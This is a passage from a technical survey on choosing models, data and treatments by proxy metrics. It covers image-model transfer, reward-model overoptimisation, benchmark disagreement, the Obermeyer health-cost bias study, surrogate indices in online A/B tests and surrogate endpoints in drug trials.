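TC-ESR, the method that Kwon and colleagues propose, tries to anticipate the new objective from its description. It gives each old task $s$ a similarity $S(s)$ to the new one, based on the kind of image, the meaning of the class names and how finely the classes divide the subject. It then weights the regret on each old task by

$$w(s) = \frac{\exp(S(s)/\lambda)}{\sum_u \exp(S(u)/\lambda)}$$

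and picks the model with the lowest weighted regret. A small $\lambda$ concentrates the weight on the most similar tasks. For the retina scans, over 99.99 percent of the weight went to the only other medical task, which uses images of tissue, and the regret was 2.2 points. The best single model for all 22 tasks, chosen with hindsight, lost 20.6 points there.

On the remaining 21 tasks the two were nearly equal, at 4.78 and 4.81 points. The method seems most useful when the record includes a task closely related to the new one. It is also sensitive to which inputs it uses. Leaving out how fine-grained the classes are raises its average regret to 8.2 points, which is worse than choosing by ImageNet.

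### Validation data from another population

The next case applies the same metric to two different populations. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 48 small neural networks on biological data, varying the learning rate, width, depth and regularisation within each pool. They ranked the networks by squared error on validation data, then by squared error on deployment data, and called the Spearman coefficient between the two rankings "rank transfer". They repeated this with 20 or 30 fresh pools per task. The table gives median errors after removing networks in which most units had stopped responding to any input.

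| Task, and what is new in use | Rank transfer | Best in the pool | Chosen by validation error | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility of molecules in fat, new molecular cores | 0.72 | 0.477 | 0.495 | 0.535 |
| Response of cells to drugs, new compounds | 0.19 | 0.667 | 0.709 | 0.730 |
| Amylase, an enzyme, mutations in other positions | 0.01 | 1.47 | 2.58 | 2.51 |
| Variants of a protein's core, all fitter than those in training | −0.10 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 23.0 |

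In the first row, choosing by validation error captures about two thirds of the possible improvement over a random choice, even though the molecules in use have unfamiliar cores. In the last row, it captures about a twentieth. The pool contained much better networks, with about twice the learning rate and four times the width of those that did best in validation. The reason is fairly clearly that every protein variant in use was fitter than any in training, so the task rewarded extrapolation, which validation data from the training range couldn't measure.

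A longer search did not fix this. Nagarsekar and colleagues ran several search methods on up to 48 configurations and compared the results with those after the first eight. The extra trials helped where rankings transferred but not on the protein core, where a standard search guided by validation error had a median error of 23.3 after 48 trials, against 22.8 for random search. Searching longer only finds candidates that score better on the old metric, which doesn't help if that metric no longer indicates which candidates are good.

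The study's main question was whether some property of the trained network could replace validation. The candidate was a measure of how strongly the network's units respond to the training data. On most tasks this measure correlated with the generalisation gap, which is the error in use minus the training error. But a network with a small gap can still be a bad choice if its training error is large. Adding the measure to validation error made the choices significantly worse on the protein core, where they most needed improvement.

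Before dead networks were removed, the measure beat validation error in all 20 amylase pools and reduced squared error by 1.39. But the typical network it picked had 99.8 percent of its units silent and predicted nearly the same value for every variant. Such a network was still a good choice by squared error, because hardly any network beat a constant guess at the training average. A biologist could not use it to decide which variants to make in the laboratory.

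An older study of image classifiers scores a larger set of selection rules on both how they rank the candidates and which one they choose. In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) adapted classifiers from labelled source images to unlabelled target images, for example from product pictures to ordinary photographs. They used six adaptation algorithms on 21 source-target pairs. For each algorithm they trained ten models and saved 20 checkpoints of each, so every choice was among 200 candidates. They then tested 15 selection rules that need no target labels.

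| Selection rule | Correlation with target accuracy | Average target accuracy of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster quality, V-measure | 0.65 | 66.3% |
| Cluster quality, adjusted Rand index | 0.62 | 63.6% |
| Accuracy on source images | 0.50 | 65.6% |
| Alignment of source and target images, MMD | 0.30 | 51.6% |
| Alignment of source and target images, CORAL | −0.47 | 56.3% |
| Best candidate, chosen with target labels | | 69.9% |

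Choosing models by source accuracy, the old objective, lost 4.3 points. The adjusted Rand index correlated better with target accuracy than source accuracy did, but selecting by it gave worse models. More surprisingly, the alignment rule with a negative correlation beat the one with a positive correlation by nearly five points.

These reversals are exceptions, though. Across all 15 rules, the published figures give a Spearman coefficient of about 0.85 between how well a rule correlates and how well it chooses. The adjusted Rand index also failed because of a single adaptation algorithm, on which the models it picked averaged 46.5 percent accuracy, against 63.8 percent for those picked by source accuracy. On the other five algorithms its picks were about a point better, so one very bad group of choices decided the comparison, as with the retina scans. The coefficient differs from the −0.83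 of Kwon and colleagues partly because the 15 rules varied much more in quality. They picked models with accuracies from 26 to 66 percent, so even a rough measure could separate good rules from bad ones, whereas the six vision-language methods differed by less than three points.

If labels from the old population mislead, artificial labels from the new one may do better. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* looked at 208 systems that listen for faults in machines. Such a system gives each recording a score, and real faults are too rare to test it on. The study made artificial faults, for instance by mixing features from different normal recordings. It then ranked the systems by a lower limit on their AUC,

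$$\text{AUC} \ge \frac{\mu^2}{V_{\text{normal}} + V_{\text{fault}} + \mu^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average gap between the scores of faults and normal recordings, and each $V$ is the variance of the scores in one group. With scores adjusted for how densely the normal recordings cluster, this chose better systems than the usual selection on a development set with real labelled faults.

A score that ranks models well on some datasets can fail on another, even when it is recomputed on the new data. In *MetaRank*, Liu, Zhao and Guo (2025) examined quick scores that predict how well a pre-trained model will do after further training on a given dataset. One of them, the H-score, ranked 11 models almost perfectly for two similar datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with top-weighted Kendall coefficients of 0.97 and 0.96. For a dataset of aircraft photographs, its coefficient was 0.01.

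### Training data chosen with small models

Developers usually choose training text for a large language model by training a small model on each available collection, ranking the collections by how well the small models perform, and training the large model on the top-ranked collection. The true value of a collection is how well a large model performs when trained on it.

Measuring how often this works requires training the larger models anyway. *DataDecide* (2025) did so for 25 collections of training data and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and evaluated the models on ten tasks. It plays roughly the same role for training data as NAS-Bench-201 does for architectures. The study scores the small models by decision accuracy, the share of pairs of collections that they rank correctly. MMLU and ARC, two tests of school and exam knowledge, took much less compute to predict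 than HellaSwag, where the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a text. SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations, was hard to predict at every size.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes why it is hard to choose a metric for the small models. Very small models often guess on benchmark questions, so their accuracies are close to chance and rank the collections mostly by luck. Their loss on general text, which measures how badly they predict the next word, is much less noisy but correlates poorly with performance on the tasks. The paper looks for other metrics to rank the same 25 collections, using models of 4 to 90 million parameters. The smallest of these take about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter run.

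This complements the advice from Heineman and colleagues, discussed earlier, to use perplexity on benchmark tasks when accuracy is too noisy. Together, the two suggest using a smooth metric on text that closely resembles the target task.

The settings of the small runs can matter as much as the metric. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* is based on more than 20,000 training runs. With ordinary learning rates, the rankings from three kinds of small model each had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from large models. With very small learning rates, the correlations rose above 0.92 for all three. Under the normal model used in earlier sections, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to decision accuracies of about 78 and 88 percent. Lowering the learning rate therefore removes nearly half of the wrong pairwise decisions without extra compute.

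This is likely because each collection has its own best learning rate. A small run at one common rate partly measures how well that rate suits the collection, which doesn't matter to someone who will tune the large model.

All these studies compare small models with somewhat larger ones. The decision accuracies above stop at 1-billion-parameter models, so they do not show whether the winning collection would also be the best choice for training a much larger model.

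### When two benchmarks rank the same models

Developers rarely test a model on the exact work users will give it. They choose the model that scores best on one benchmark and hope it would also do best on another benchmark or in real use.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, which both test language models on cybersecurity. In both, models rate the severity of a software weakness and name the group behind an attack. The two benchmarks ranked the same ten models quite differently, with Kendall coefficients of 0.29 for the severity ratings and 0.24 for naming attackers. Individual models moved by up to five places. The benchmarks differ in how they extract an answer from a model's text, whether they accept alternative names for a hacker group, and how they award points.

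The same study found that a single factor explains 95 percent of the variation in accuracy across its tasks. Such a factor can mainly reflect the gap between strong and weak models, and models with similar scores can change order from test to test with little effect on it. The 95 percent figure therefore does not show that the tests are interchangeable.

Changing one parameter of a metric can change which method scores best. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods that predict how cells react when biologists switch off a gene. One of their four metrics was precision, the share of the genes a method lists as most affected that really are among the most affected. Raising the maximum length of the list from 50 genes to 4,000 changed the best method in 26 of 30 evaluations (86.7 percent). For the other three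 metrics, the best method changed in at most a third of evaluations.

Much of this instability came from a mistake in testing. Many of the methods predict one average reaction per gene, while the real data contain many individual cells. The evaluation software copied each prediction many times to match the size of the real data, and a statistical test then treated the copies as independent cells. Comparing a hundred copies with a hundred real cells inflates the test statistic by a factor of about 7.6, so tiny predicted effects pass as significant and fill the longer lists. An engineer who switched methods after the change of cut-off would have been responding partly to this error. When a new metric favors a different method, it is worth checking the metric for errors before concluding that the original choice was wrong.

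Rankings can also disagree without changing the choice. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) compared nine DPO configurations on four chat benchmarks. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the average Spearman coefficient between benchmarks was only 0.32, but it was 0.92 without one of them, AlpacaEval. Four benchmarks make six pairs, so the three pairs with AlpacaEval must have averaged about −0.28. Yet the study selected the same configurations by its combined scores with and without AlpacaEval, so the low average coefficient would have wrongly suggested that dropping AlpacaEval would change the choice.

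The harm from a disagreement between metrics depends on how far apart the models are. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the effects of changes inside a company. Its ranking of 12 models had a Spearman coefficient of 0.92 with a ranking based on real changes, and the same five models took the top five places in both. The benchmark's second-place model came fifth in the real-change ranking, but the models in fourth to eighth place in that ranking were nearly tied, with scores between −1.18 and −0.98. The agreement also rests on few cases, since leaving out two changes at American banks lowers the coefficient to 0.73.

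*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found larger shifts among 21 language models that judge other models' answers. It measured how often the judges agreed with reference verdicts on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which reflects people's preferences, the highest and lowest agreement rates were 13.5 percentage points apart. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the gap was 60.4 points. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and nineteenth on JudgeBench.

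A team that chose this judge for its MT-Bench rank would have had a model close to the best on that metric, but it could have done much worse on questions with a correct answer. This is the same near-tie problem as in the pool of six, but with real models. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the top three judges on all three benchmarks, so the changes in rank between benchmarks matter most to teams that can't use either.

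Running all these benchmarks on every new model takes money and time, so some researchers predict the missing scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) does this for 133 benchmarks, using the known scores. It also estimates how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much several predictors disagree. Disagreement is a sensible warning sign, but it may be absent when a new model is stronger than all earlier ones, which is a case of candidate drift. Predictors that all learned from the same older models may agree and still be wrong about the new one.

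### Reward models and the answers they select

Developers use a reward model's scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), developers train the language model to write answers that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better. The reward model is right if it gives that answer the higher score. This measure treats all pairs alike, as Kendall's coefficient does. Suppose a reward model ranks 16 answers correctly except that it puts the worst one first. It gets 15 of the 120 pairs wrong, an accuracy of 87.5 percent, but best-of-16 returns the worst answer.

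*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied in 2022 what happens as this kind of selection gets stronger. A large reward model stood in for human judges, smaller ones learned from its verdicts, and the researchers selected answers by the smaller models' scores. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones. Under best-of-N sampling, the gain in true quality followed

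$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

which rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. The KL divergence for best-of-N is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, so $d$ is 1.9 for 100 answers and only 2.4 for 1,000. This is Goodhart's law at work, since neither the reward models nor the standard of quality changed along the curve.

More recent work has tested whether a benchmark for reward models can be used to choose the right one for training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. The language model started with an average score of 54.1 on a set of tasks. A version trained by DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3, and the best of the PPO runs scored higher. But performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the language model, or was trained on different prompts than the PPO run.

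A reward model's usefulness in PPO depends on the language model it is paired with, but its pair accuracy does not. A team that uses its reward model with a new language model therefore changes the objective, while the benchmark score stays the same. *RewardBench 2* also cites earlier findings that reward models with different accuracies can give similar results in PPO.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) studies reward models meant to follow individual users' preferences. It ranks reward models on three benchmarks, including its own, and compares each ranking with the results of best-of-N sampling and PPO.

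| Benchmark used for the ranking | Spearman, best-of-N | Spearman, PPO | NDCG, best-of-N | NDCG, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The new benchmark does best in every column, but its Spearman coefficients are low. They match values that rankings of six models can produce, and with so few models a coefficient of 0.37 could easily be chance. The NDCG values look much better because NDCG puts most of its weight on the top places and because even poor rankings can score fairly high. The two older benchmarks are almost uncorrelated with the results and still get 0.66 to 0.70. The new benchmark is probably better at placing good reward models near the top, but it gives little information about the order of the rest. Measuring the regret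 of choosing its top-ranked model would be a more direct test.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports results of that more direct kind, though for its developers' own product. They trained a language model with their earlier reward model and with a new one. It averaged 31.6 over four chat benchmarks with the old reward model and 38.2 with the new one. Their new reward models agreed with human judges on 71.0 to 81.2 percent of comparisons, depending on size. The better reward model produced the better chatbot, but a developer can't infer from one comparison how often this holds, especially for reward models that are closer in quality.

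### Which of these studies test objective drift

Some of the failures above happened without any change of target. SWAB and the adjusted Rand index both use information about the new task, yet they misjudged which candidate was best on it. The overoptimised reward models also failed at the top of their ranking, although the standard they were judged against stayed the same. In the work on training data, the developers knew from the start that they wanted a good large model and used small ones as a proxy. Most of the reward-model benchmarks are also proxies for a target that was known from the start.

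The table lists the comparisons in which the candidates and the method of choosing stayed the same and the metric changed.

| Choice made by | Then judged by | What happened to the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | accuracy on 22 other tasks | average regret of 7.2 points |
| Accuracy on source images | accuracy on target images | 4.3 points below the best candidate |
| Validation error on familiar data | error on new molecules, drugs and proteins | from close to the best to no better than random |
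| Combined score with AlpacaEval | combined score without it | no loss |
| Precision with up to 50 genes | precision with up to 4,000 genes | a different winner in 26 of 30 evaluations, size of loss not given |
| One benchmark for cybersecurity or for judges | another benchmark for the same skill | large changes of rank, size of loss not given |
| *RehearsalBench* | real changes in companies | same top five, second place fell to fifth |

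Only the first four rows show how much performance was lost when the metric changed, and in the fourth the change was small. None of these comparisons includes a surrogate fitted to labels on metric A, so they test only the step from metric A to metric B. Ma and Zhao's experiment tests the whole chain from surrogate to A to B, but only on three image datasets where architectures rank almost identically. Testing the whole chain under a large change would not require training any more architectures, since Tu and colleagues have already measured all 15,625 cells of NAS-Bench-201 on muscle signals and fluid flow. It would require fitting surrogates to CIFAR-10 accuracies and looking up how the cells they rate highest perform on those two tasks.

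## Proxy outcomes in health care and online experiments

Hospitals and online companies also choose by one metric when they care about another. A hospital may choose patients for a care programme, and an online company chooses changes to its product. The outcome they care about can take months or years to observe, so they rely on one they can measure sooner.

### Selecting patients by predicted cost

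Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses a team of nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these algorithms, using the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

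The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the total cost of the patient's care in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 on average for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

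Cost and illness are highly correlated, because sicker patients generally receive more care. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, child care and mistrust of doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore gives a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient, and more of the very ill patients who miss the cut-off are Black.

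To measure the effect on enrolment, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A better algorithm would probably achieve a smaller change, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, and this information would not have been available when they were scored.

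The programme's purpose had not changed, so this was a metric that was wrong from the start, not objective drift.

### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. One label was avoidable costs, which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest, among patients not used in training.

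| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

They are generous in describing the three models' performance as notably similar, apart from the racial make-up of the groups. Selecting by predicted cost captures 10.5 percent of chronic conditions when 14.8 percent was possible, a loss of 29 percent. Selecting by predicted illness loses 27 percent of the costs that the cost model captures. The model trained on avoidable costs is a reasonable compromise, since it loses 14 percent on total costs and 12 percent on chronic conditions.

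Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. The enrolled patients had 3.3 percent of all active chronic conditions. Enrolling the same number of patients with the highest predicted costs would have covered 4.7 percent of these conditions, and enrolling those with the worst predicted health would have covered 7.6 percent. These simulations leave out administrative obstacles to enrolment, so some of the gap may have been unavoidable.

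After the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same predictors and training procedure. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. This result comes from development work, not from a new version in use at hospitals.

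The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. The programme is meant to help patients, but extra appointments may not help the sickest patients most. Health systems assume that patients with greater need benefit more, and none of these comparisons tests that assumption.

### Later checks of the health-cost result

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found a similar bias in a nationally representative American survey, and models trained on the survey to predict high expenses inherited it. Together with the manufacturer's own analysis, this is good evidence that the problem was not limited to one hospital. Much of the later work re-analyses synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, which were generated to resemble the real records without exposing patients. These re-analyses can explain the original result but can't confirm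 it independently.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the cost score into a prediction of chronic illness and found no detectable error on average. They grouped patients by the features that predict illness. The converted score underestimated illness in the sickest third of the records and overestimated it in the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, where the score's error also differed between Black and White patients. Part of the disparity therefore comes from errors that affect all very ill patients, so correcting only the difference between the two groups would not remove it.

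Adding predictors to a model trained on a proxy can increase its bias. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) trained simple and complex models to predict future costs and checked how well they identified patients with at least three chronic diseases. It concluded that leaving out some predictors can make the selection more accurate and fairer when only a proxy label is available. A likely reason is that some predictors mainly reflect how easily a patient gets care, which helps predict spending but not illness.

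Enrolling patients in the programme can also change the costs that the model is trained to predict. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found that cost misclassifies patients' health at different rates depending on whether they are enrolled. Enrolled patients may cost more because they receive more care, even if they are no sicker. A hospital that retrains its model on later costs would then be training it partly on the effects of its own earlier enrolment decisions.

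Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured label is harder to detect than other kinds. More tests against the original label can't reveal it, just as they can't reveal objective drift, but a small number of patients may be enough to find it once their other outcomes have been recorded. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, were enough to tell which of the three labels was least biased.

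### Predicting long-term effects from short experiments

Online companies usually test a change with an A/B test. They show the new version to a random group of users, keep the old version for another group, and compare the two. A company may want to know how many users will still be active in six months, but typical tests last from three days to three months. That range comes from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

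A surrogate index is a model that predicts the long-term outcome from short-term behaviour. The company fits it to users whose long-term outcome it already knows, then uses it to predict the outcome $\hat{\mu}_i$ of each user $i$ in a new test. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the users with the new version, $N_1$, and those with the old one, $N_0$:

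$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{|N_1|}\sum_{i \in N_1}\hat{\mu}_i - \frac{1}{|N_0|}\sum_{i \in N_0}\hat{\mu}_i.$$

For this to equal the true effect on average, three assumptions must hold:

- Full mediation: the change affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term behaviour in the model.
- No unmeasured confounding: nothing outside the model influences both the short-term behaviour and the long-term outcome. Free time does, for example, since people with more of it are more active this week and also more likely to stay.
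- Transportability: the relationship in the old data also holds for the users and the change in the new test.

Suppose a video service uses a model to predict how a change will affect average daily viewing over two months. For each extra hour a day in the first two weeks, the model predicts 0.9 extra hours a day over the two months. If a change adds 0.10 hours in the first two weeks, its predicted effect is therefore 0.09 hours. But if the change also bores viewers from the third week on, lowering the two-month average by 0.15 hours, the true effect is a loss of 0.06 hours, which the first two weeks of data would not show.

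Many of the experts Sigerson and colleagues interviewed doubted that these assumptions held on their own platforms. The paper also cites a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which methods that relied on non-experimental data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, using 1,098 test groups from Netflix's tests of its personalisation algorithms. Their index used the outcome on each of the first 14 days to predict the outcome's daily average over 63 days. For each change, they compared the index's result (a significant gain, a significant loss or neither) with the result from the full 63 days.

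The verdicts agreed about 95 percent of the time. But about 79 percent of the 63-day results were not significant, so always answering "neither" would have been right about 79 percent of the time. The results for launches are more informative. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79 percent also had a significant gain after 63 days, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65 percent of all the changes that had a significant gain after 63 days.

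The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues also report that about 86.5 percent of index results were not significant. With shares of 86.5 and 79 percent, the verdicts can agree at most 92.5 percent of the time. Some of the agreement also arises because the first 14 days make up 22 percent of the 63-day average. A group that happens to contain unusually keen viewers will look good on both measures.

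Zhang and colleagues argue that the faster tests are still worth the missed launches. If Netflix found 65 percent of the good changes, it would need about 53 percent more experiments to make the same gains, and two-week tests would allow up to 300 percent more. This assumes that the extra experiments require few resources and test equally good ideas.

The study supports using two-week results to predict two-month results, but two months may not be long enough. At Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double between two months and one year. A company that starts judging changes by their effect after a year has changed its objective, and the Netflix comparison doesn't cover the new objective.

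### When early and late effects point in opposite directions

The experts largely agreed that a short-term gain rarely becomes a long-term loss, or the reverse. They thought published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make more interesting reading. Reversals were more common for changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games and some pricing tests. Sigerson and colleagues reported the reversals in the first three rows below. The effect in the last row shrank but did not reverse.

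| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | activity higher by most measures after a month | activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | less time spent | more time spent after a year |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | watch time up after three months |
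| Pinterest added badges | daily users up 7% | daily users up 2.5% |

A company that selects for early activity would tend to pick the low-quality content that later drives users away. An index fitted mostly to other kinds of change could fail in this case even if its overall record is excellent.

It is also hard to know how rare reversals are, because most tests stop too early to find them. The experts noted that companies often have too few long experiments to detect when an index's assumptions fail. They preferred indexes learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary user data, but few platforms have enough long experiments to build them. The paper concludes that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment for building or checking an index.

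### How companies rank proxy metrics

Many companies pick one fast metric to stand in for the slow outcome they care about, which practitioners call the north star. They look at past experiments and choose the metric on which the effects most closely followed the effects on the north star.

Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studies a well-known flaw in this procedure. Both effects come from the same customers, so they share the same luck. If the group with the new version happens to include more big spenders, both its orders and its profit look better, even if the new version does nothing. The observed covariance between the two effects is therefore

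$$\text{observed covariance} = \Sigma_{12} + \Omega_{12},$$

where $\Sigma_{12}$ is the covariance of the true effects and $\Omega_{12}$ comes from shared luck. Researchers at Netflix, Google and Booking have developed methods that subtract $\Omega_{12}$. This gives a better estimate of $\Sigma_{12}$, but Provenzano shows that it can give a worse ranking of proxies.

In Provenzano's example, proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 and a shared-luck term of 1.0, while proxy B has 0.8 and 0.4, so A is the better proxy. Before the correction, A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.2. The correction removes the shared-luck term, which leaves 1.0 and 0.8, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having few experiments. If the standard error of the gap is 0.5 both before and after the correction, and the errors are normal, the uncorrected ranking is right about 95 percent of the time and the corrected one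 about 66 percent. The corrected ranking needs sixteen times as many experiments to be right as often.

This works only if better proxies also share more luck with the north star. Clicks and purchases may be correlated across customers, for example, but misleading headlines can raise clicks and lower purchases. Keeping the shared-luck term would then favour a bad proxy.

To find out which case applied, Provenzano used 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies from one consumer platform, with profit up to four weeks after each experiment as the north star. Provenzano divided each experiment's customers at random into two halves and measured the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on profit in the other, so that the two effects shared no luck. Across the 69 proxies, agreement between these separately measured effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with the amount of luck the proxy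 and profit shared when measured on the same customers. Shared luck therefore did help to identify good proxies on this platform.

In a simulation based on the same data, the uncorrected method put 82 percent of pairs of proxies in the right order. Two methods that removed all the shared noise got 73 and 64 percent right, and a milder one that corrected only for noise in the proxy got 85 percent. When Provenzano set the shared noise to zero, the uncorrected method fell to 60 percent and most of the corrections did better. The corrections did poorly on the original data mainly because profit was so noisy that only about a tenth of the variation in its measured effects was real.

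The ranking also needs checking on experiments that weren't used to produce it. Provenzano ranked the proxies on some experiments, used the rankings to make decisions in others, and measured how much those decisions gained. Each decision and the measurement of its gain have to use different customers. Using the same customers for both more than doubled the measured gain of the uncorrected method, from 0.249 to 0.562. With separate customers, the order of the methods nearly matched the simulation's prediction, but no single difference between them was statistically significant. One platform's data are not enough to advise other companies against the correction, but those companies can repeat the test on their own experiments, again with separate customers.

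Netflix has used the same check to change its proxy. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* compared the old proxy with a new one on 123 past tests, chosen because they resembled the future tests in which the company wanted to use the proxy. The new proxy did better, and Netflix has since computed it for 257 tests. The evidence comes from changes meant to increase engagement, so a pricing test would need its own check. A proxy that works for most users can also fail for some groups, and *PROXIMA* (2026) offers a method for finding those groups.

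### Deciding whom to treat on a limited budget

A company that launches every beneficial change only needs its proxy to predict the direction of each effect correctly, but a company that can pay for only some changes also needs the proxy to rank them correctly. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes*, study this distinction for rules that decide which people receive a treatment, such as an advertisement.

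One of their examples shows that a proxy can be strongly correlated with the outcome of interest and still give the wrong direction for a treatment's effect. Suppose an advertisement raises each customer's visits by 1 and lowers purchases by 1, and half of the customers make 10 more visits and 10 more purchases than the rest. With the random variation in their model, visits and purchases have a correlation of 0.94. A rule based on visits would show the advertisement to everyone, while a rule based on purchases would show it to no one.

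In another example, the advertisement raises both visits and purchases for every customer, but the customers whose visits rise most are those whose purchases rise least. Let $x$ be a customer trait spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose the advertisement raises visits by $3 + 2x$ and purchases by $3 - 2x$. With an unlimited budget, both rules treat every customer. If the budget covers half of them, the visit rule picks those with $x$ above 0.5, whose purchases rise by 1.5 on average, while the other half would have gained 2.5. Choosing by visits is therefore worse than choosing at random, which would raise purchases by 2 on average among the customers treated.

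These examples are constructed, and visits worked much better as a surrogate on real data. Xu and colleagues tested two surrogates for purchases on a large dataset from the advertising company Criteo: whether users saw the advertisement and whether they visited the advertiser's page. Rules based on either one did substantially better than random assignment. The constructed examples show that the relation between surrogate and outcome isn't enough to predict such success, so a company has to measure the treatment's effect on both.

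### Surrogate endpoints in drug trials

In a drug trial, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for how well or how long patients live, such as the amount of virus in the blood of people with HIV. Researchers validate a surrogate by pooling many trials and checking whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. As in the advertising examples, it isn't enough for the surrogate and the outcome to be correlated across patients.

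Regulators accept a surrogate only for a particular disease and type of drug, because another type of drug may affect patients in ways that the surrogate doesn't measure. Statins lower LDL cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Torcetrapib, which works by a different mechanism, also lowered LDL cholesterol, but its developer stopped a large trial in 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug than in the comparison group. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lists the disease, the patients and the drug's mechanism for each surrogate endpoint in its published table.

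The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition when a surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in further trials, which measure the outcome itself instead of predicting it from the surrogate. A 2022 law allows the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and gives it a faster procedure for withdrawing approval if the trial fails.

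The FDA gave bevacizumab accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no improvement in survival, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2011. The drug remained approved for other cancers based on separate evidence.

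## How benchmark makers, regulators and banks handle re-certification

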